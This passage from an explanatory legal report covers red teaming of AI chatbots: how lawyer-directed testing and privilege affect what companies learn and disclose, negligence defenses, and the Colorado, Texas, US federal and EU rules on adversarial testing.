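They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. The lawyers also restricted direct contact between the investigators and the client, insisted on investigators who didn't know the client's network, and let few of the client's employees see the conclusions. They frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. Increasingly, they told investigators not to write a final report at all. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that all this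 substantially reduces a company's ability to learn from a breach and make lasting repairs. It also makes it harder for insurers to work out which defences are effective.

Interviews are good for discovering such practices and the reasons for them, but not for counting the later breaches the secrecy caused. The findings also come mainly from the aftermath of attacks, when a lawsuit may already be coming. A company testing a chatbot before launch still has a product to fix, so it has more reason to ask for recommendations. Eichen and colleagues, like Burt, want the tests documented, which is the opposite of telling investigators to write nothing. But some of their advice closely matches what the interviewees described, including the separate vendor, the small group of readers and the reluctance to tell regulators much.

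The two-track approach partly addresses this problem. If the business team tests the product separately, it can share its results freely and engineers can learn from them, while the lawyers keep their own report confidential. The two tracks are easier to separate after a data breach than when testing a chatbot, because a single chatbot failure is often both a product fault and a legal risk.

If the legal team finds the location problem, it can share the finding with the engineers who need it to fix the problem. It probably can't share it with the team building the company's next chatbot, which has no part in the fix and may make the same mistake. If the business team finds the problem instead, everyone in the company can learn from it, but a plaintiff can demand the report, so the company again has a reason not to write things down.

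One way around this is to pass on the lesson without the legal analysis, for example as a rule that no product may give a model the user's location without permission. The next team would know what to avoid, but not how the testers found the failure or how often it occurred. Two tracks also cost more than one. DLA Piper found that companies often leave testing until just before launch and that leaders ask for "responsible" AI without paying enough for it. Such companies will struggle to fund one testing team, let alone two with different vendors.

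Neither track does much for people outside the company. In *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, researchers from the institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance observe that the public can test systems companies have already built but has no direct say in those still in development. An organiser of one public exercise told them that a broad range of people should keep defining what safety means. The researchers want companies to respond to what the public finds and to involve people earlier.

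Lawyer-led testing gives the public even less of a role, because the lawyers have a reason to keep the results private. A second track lets more employees see some of the findings, but it gives no say in the testing to someone like the New York tenant whose landlord turns them away on a chatbot's advice, and who may never have used the chatbot.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law on breaches instead. Material from an investigation would stay confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for AI tests would let engineers write frankly and give outsiders some of the results. Companies would no longer need to put a lawyer in charge to get privilege, but they would still need one to spot answers like the one about rental assistance.

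## Does red teaming protect a company in court, and what do governments ask for?

Red teaming can help a company defend itself against a claim of negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care to prevent a harm it could have foreseen. In Burt's method, the ranked list of harms shows what the company foresaw, and the test records and repairs show how it responded. But the records can help the plaintiff if they show that the company knew about a serious flaw and launched anyway.

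Negligence matters because legislatures have so far required little of AI developers before they release a model. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, will largely govern the most advanced models until that changes. US courts have begun to hear the first large group of these cases.

A 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, offers a simple way to think about reasonable care. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

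B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations and has 200,000 conversations a year. That makes 20 dangerous answers. If two of them injure someone, at an average cost of $20,000, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. The pharmacy should then pay for a $15,000 fix, but perhaps not for a $150,000 one. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and they might not forgive a company that did. But it does show what red teaming changes. Before the test, the pharmacy could say it had no reason to expect such answers, and afterwards it has an estimate of P in its own files.

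A clean result may be weak evidence of care, since a few hundred prompts will usually miss a failure this rare, and an injured customer's expert witness would surely say so. The pharmacy would do better to show that it had red teamed the most dangerous topics directly.

Being careful is also not a defense to several of the claims on ZwillGen's list of common risks. A company can be liable for copying under US copyright law even if it was careful, though care may reduce the damages. Job applicants can base some discrimination claims on unequal results alone. In such cases, testing helps mainly by preventing the violation.

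Some legal scholars would extend this kind of strict liability to AI harms in general, which would make test records much less useful as a defense. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. But Ramakrishnan would also let some cases reach a jury without further proof of carelessness, such as when a model does something that closely resembles a deliberate crime. Test records would be especially important to the developer in these cases, because the jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour.

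### The cost of showing the tests

A company can't rely on tests in court if it refuses to disclose them. If lawyers directed the tests under privilege, using the results as evidence usually waives that privilege, and the waiver may cover more than the company meant to reveal. Eichen and colleagues warn that disclosing even a summary can expose the full report and related documents.

The court decides whether fairness requires the company to hand over the rest. According to Eichen and colleagues, it weighs three factors:

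- **Purpose.** Waiver is more likely if the company disclosed the material to gain an advantage. Courts have repeatedly refused to let companies use privilege as both a sword and a shield.
- **Harm to the opponent.** Waiver is more likely if the company showed only the favourable results.
- **Detail.** Quoting the report, or revealing the lawyers' analysis or the facts behind it, is riskier than describing the work in general terms.

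Suppose the chatbot that uses people's locations did so in 40 of 100 attempts in March and, after a repair, in none in May. Users sue, and the company wants to show the jury the May result. All three factors count against the company, because it would be revealing exact figures to win the case while withholding the bad ones. The court would probably order it to produce the March report too. That may be fine if the company launched the chatbot in June, because the two reports together would show that it found and fixed the problem before launch. If it launched in April, they would also show that it exposed its customers to a flaw it knew about.

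Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing from the tests to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and general. They also say a company should never disclose strategically to gain an advantage. A company that relies on its privileged tests in court is disclosing them to gain an advantage, so it can't also follow this advice.

Testing on two tracks partly solves this problem. The company could defend itself with the business team's records, which were never privileged, and withhold the lawyers' report. But the business team wasn't looking for legal problems, so its records may contain little about the one in dispute. If the company argued that it had been careful because its lawyers had checked the product, it would put their advice at issue and could lose privilege over it. A company should therefore decide in advance which tests it may want to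 show a jury, even though it won't yet know the results.

OpenAI could face this choice in a suit that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, filed in October 2026 (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Paxton accuses the company of deceptive marketing about safety and of failing to protect young users (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). OpenAI could answer the marketing claim by producing the safety tests behind its statements. If its lawyers directed any of those tests, Texas could then ask for the results that OpenAI left out.

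Ramakrishnan argues more generally that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks, and argues that changing the liability rules can't adequately fix the problem. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

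### Colorado's defense and its repeal

A legislature can also encourage testing by making it a defense. Colorado and Texas both did this, but Colorado has since voted to drop its version.

Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The act also gave them an affirmative defense, which excuses a defendant even if the accusation is true. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a company using this defense had to find and fix the violation through red teaming, user feedback or an internal review, and had to comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one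 from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

So red teaming alone was not enough. The company also had to prove that it met the conditions, which would have been difficult without showing its tests to the state. The defense applied only when the attorney general sued, so a company could not use it against a rejected job applicant who brought a claim under another law.

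The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defense. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defense matters less than it appears, because the new duties are clearer. A company mostly has to tell people that it uses an automated tool, explain decisions that go against them and offer a human review, and it can check whether it has done these things much more easily than whether it has taken reasonable care.

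The new law may nevertheless discourage companies from testing their systems thoroughly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) normally requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, a rule that expires in 2030. The attorney general can skip this step if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and a red team's report could be evidence that it knew. Developers must also tell their business customers about known risks and limitations, so a developer that never tests its system will have less to disclose.

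The attorney general's office was still drafting the detailed rules in late October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the office to count violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only if they are systemic or uncorrected. This would help companies that test, because they wouldn't lose the 60 days over a flaw they found and promptly fixed.

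The new law exempts many chatbots. A system that answers questions or generates content is exempt if nobody intends or markets it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Complying with the new law is also not a defense under any other law.

### The Texas defense

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars courts from finding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) describes this as an affirmative defense for both developers and the companies that put a system into use.

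Colorado's defense required a company to cure the violation, but the Texas clause has no such condition. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation and did nothing, which a court might be reluctant to accept. Companies still have a good reason to fix the problem, because the attorney general has to give 60 days' notice before suing and can't sue if, in that time, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another. Otherwise, penalties start at $10,000 for a curable violation and reach $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

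The defense is broad, but the act covers very little of what Burt's red teams look for. Its main prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. For example, a company may not build a system intended to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent to discriminate. A red team can find that a hiring tool favours men, but it is unlikely to find evidence that the company wanted this. The act also requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, regardless of intent, and testers could find that a clinic's chatbot never does so.

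Only the state can enforce the act, so injured users can't sue under it. The defense covers only actions that the attorney general brings under the act. Kite reports that Paxton sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, where this defense doesn't apply.

The lawyers' directory Best Lawyers advises companies to keep records, because a company with nothing documented "has no defense and 60 days to build one". The statute gives every defendant a presumption that it used reasonable care, whether or not it tested anything, although Best Lawyers describes this as a benefit for companies that find violations by red teaming. The additional benefit of red teaming is the separate bar on liability.

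To use that bar, a company would have to show how it found the violation. Sharing results with a regulator can waive privilege, so a company might defeat the attorney general's claim but give useful evidence to private plaintiffs suing under other laws. How much this matters depends partly on how aggressively the state enforces the act, which a new attorney general, Nathan Johnson, will soon decide. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reported his election in November 2026.

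### From voluntary promises to voluntary review

Burt wrote in January 2024 that governments' answer to generative AI was red teaming. The White House had been promoting it for six months by then. He doesn't name a policy in his summary on ZwillGen's website, but two fit his description.

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), was to red-team their models internally and externally for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Most of the companies already tested their own models, but this was the first time all seven had agreed to let outsiders do so before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing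 of AI systems*. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones more powerful than any then available. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier, so the promise didn't cover the models most businesses were using at the time.

The executive order of October 2023 made part of this a duty. Its definition of red teaming was broad enough to include the legal failures that interest Burt, but the duty was much narrower. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power had to notify the government before training and share their red teaming results with the Commerce Department, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order also required NIST to write rigorous standards for red teaming.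 President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but NIST's risk framework stayed in place because it is a separate, voluntary standard.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order. It invites developers to give federal agencies access to certain advanced models 30 days before release, so the government can find and repair security weaknesses the models could exploit. Agencies are to assess models' hacking abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Crowell & Moring point out that the 2023 order didn't ask developers to hand over the models themselves. But the new order requires no safety testing and gives the government no power to stop a release. It also concentrates on cybersecurity, so a federal reviewer would have little reason to check whether a model defames people or invents refund policies.

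The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, and regulators have been able to enforce this since August 2026. Like the 2023 order, the requirement applies to the few companies that build such models. A retailer that licenses one for its customer service chatbot would not normally have to red team it under this rule.

Like the retailer, most of the companies Burt advises use other companies' models, so none of these federal or European measures requires them to red team. The measures could still affect them indirectly, because courts often look at what other careful companies do when deciding what counts as reasonable care. If red teaming becomes routine, a company that skips it will find that choice harder to defend. But the seven developers' promise about their most powerful future models is weak evidence of what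 a retailer should do with a chatbot.

### Burt's prediction

Burt expects the states to make most of the new rules. In the 2026 interview with Red Clover Advisors, he predicted a patchwork of state laws unless Congress acts. He thought it probably wouldn't, just as it had failed to pass a general privacy law. He would prefer a federal law. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state regulation by executive order, but Burt doubts this can work without legislation. He noted that even Texas, usually reluctant to cross a Republican administration, has passed an AI act.

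The two state laws fit his prediction so far. From January, a company operating in both states will have a red teaming defense in Texas and none in Colorado, and the laws cover different conduct. Lawsuits could still reduce the number of differing state laws. xAI has brought one case, and the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks the Justice Department may challenge the Colorado law, relying on an order that tells it to oppose "onerous" state rules.

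Burt told Red Clover Advisors that regulators have few resources and a limited understanding of fast-moving technology, so the best they can do is make companies identify, document and deal with the risks of each use, with help from outside experts. NIST's framework, which he helped write, takes this approach. Under Texas law, a company can also avoid liability for violations it finds through an internal review if it substantially follows the framework's companion document for generative AI. But Burt doesn't expect written rules alone to change many companies' behaviour. He thinks that will take some large failures and "very serious regulatory fines".
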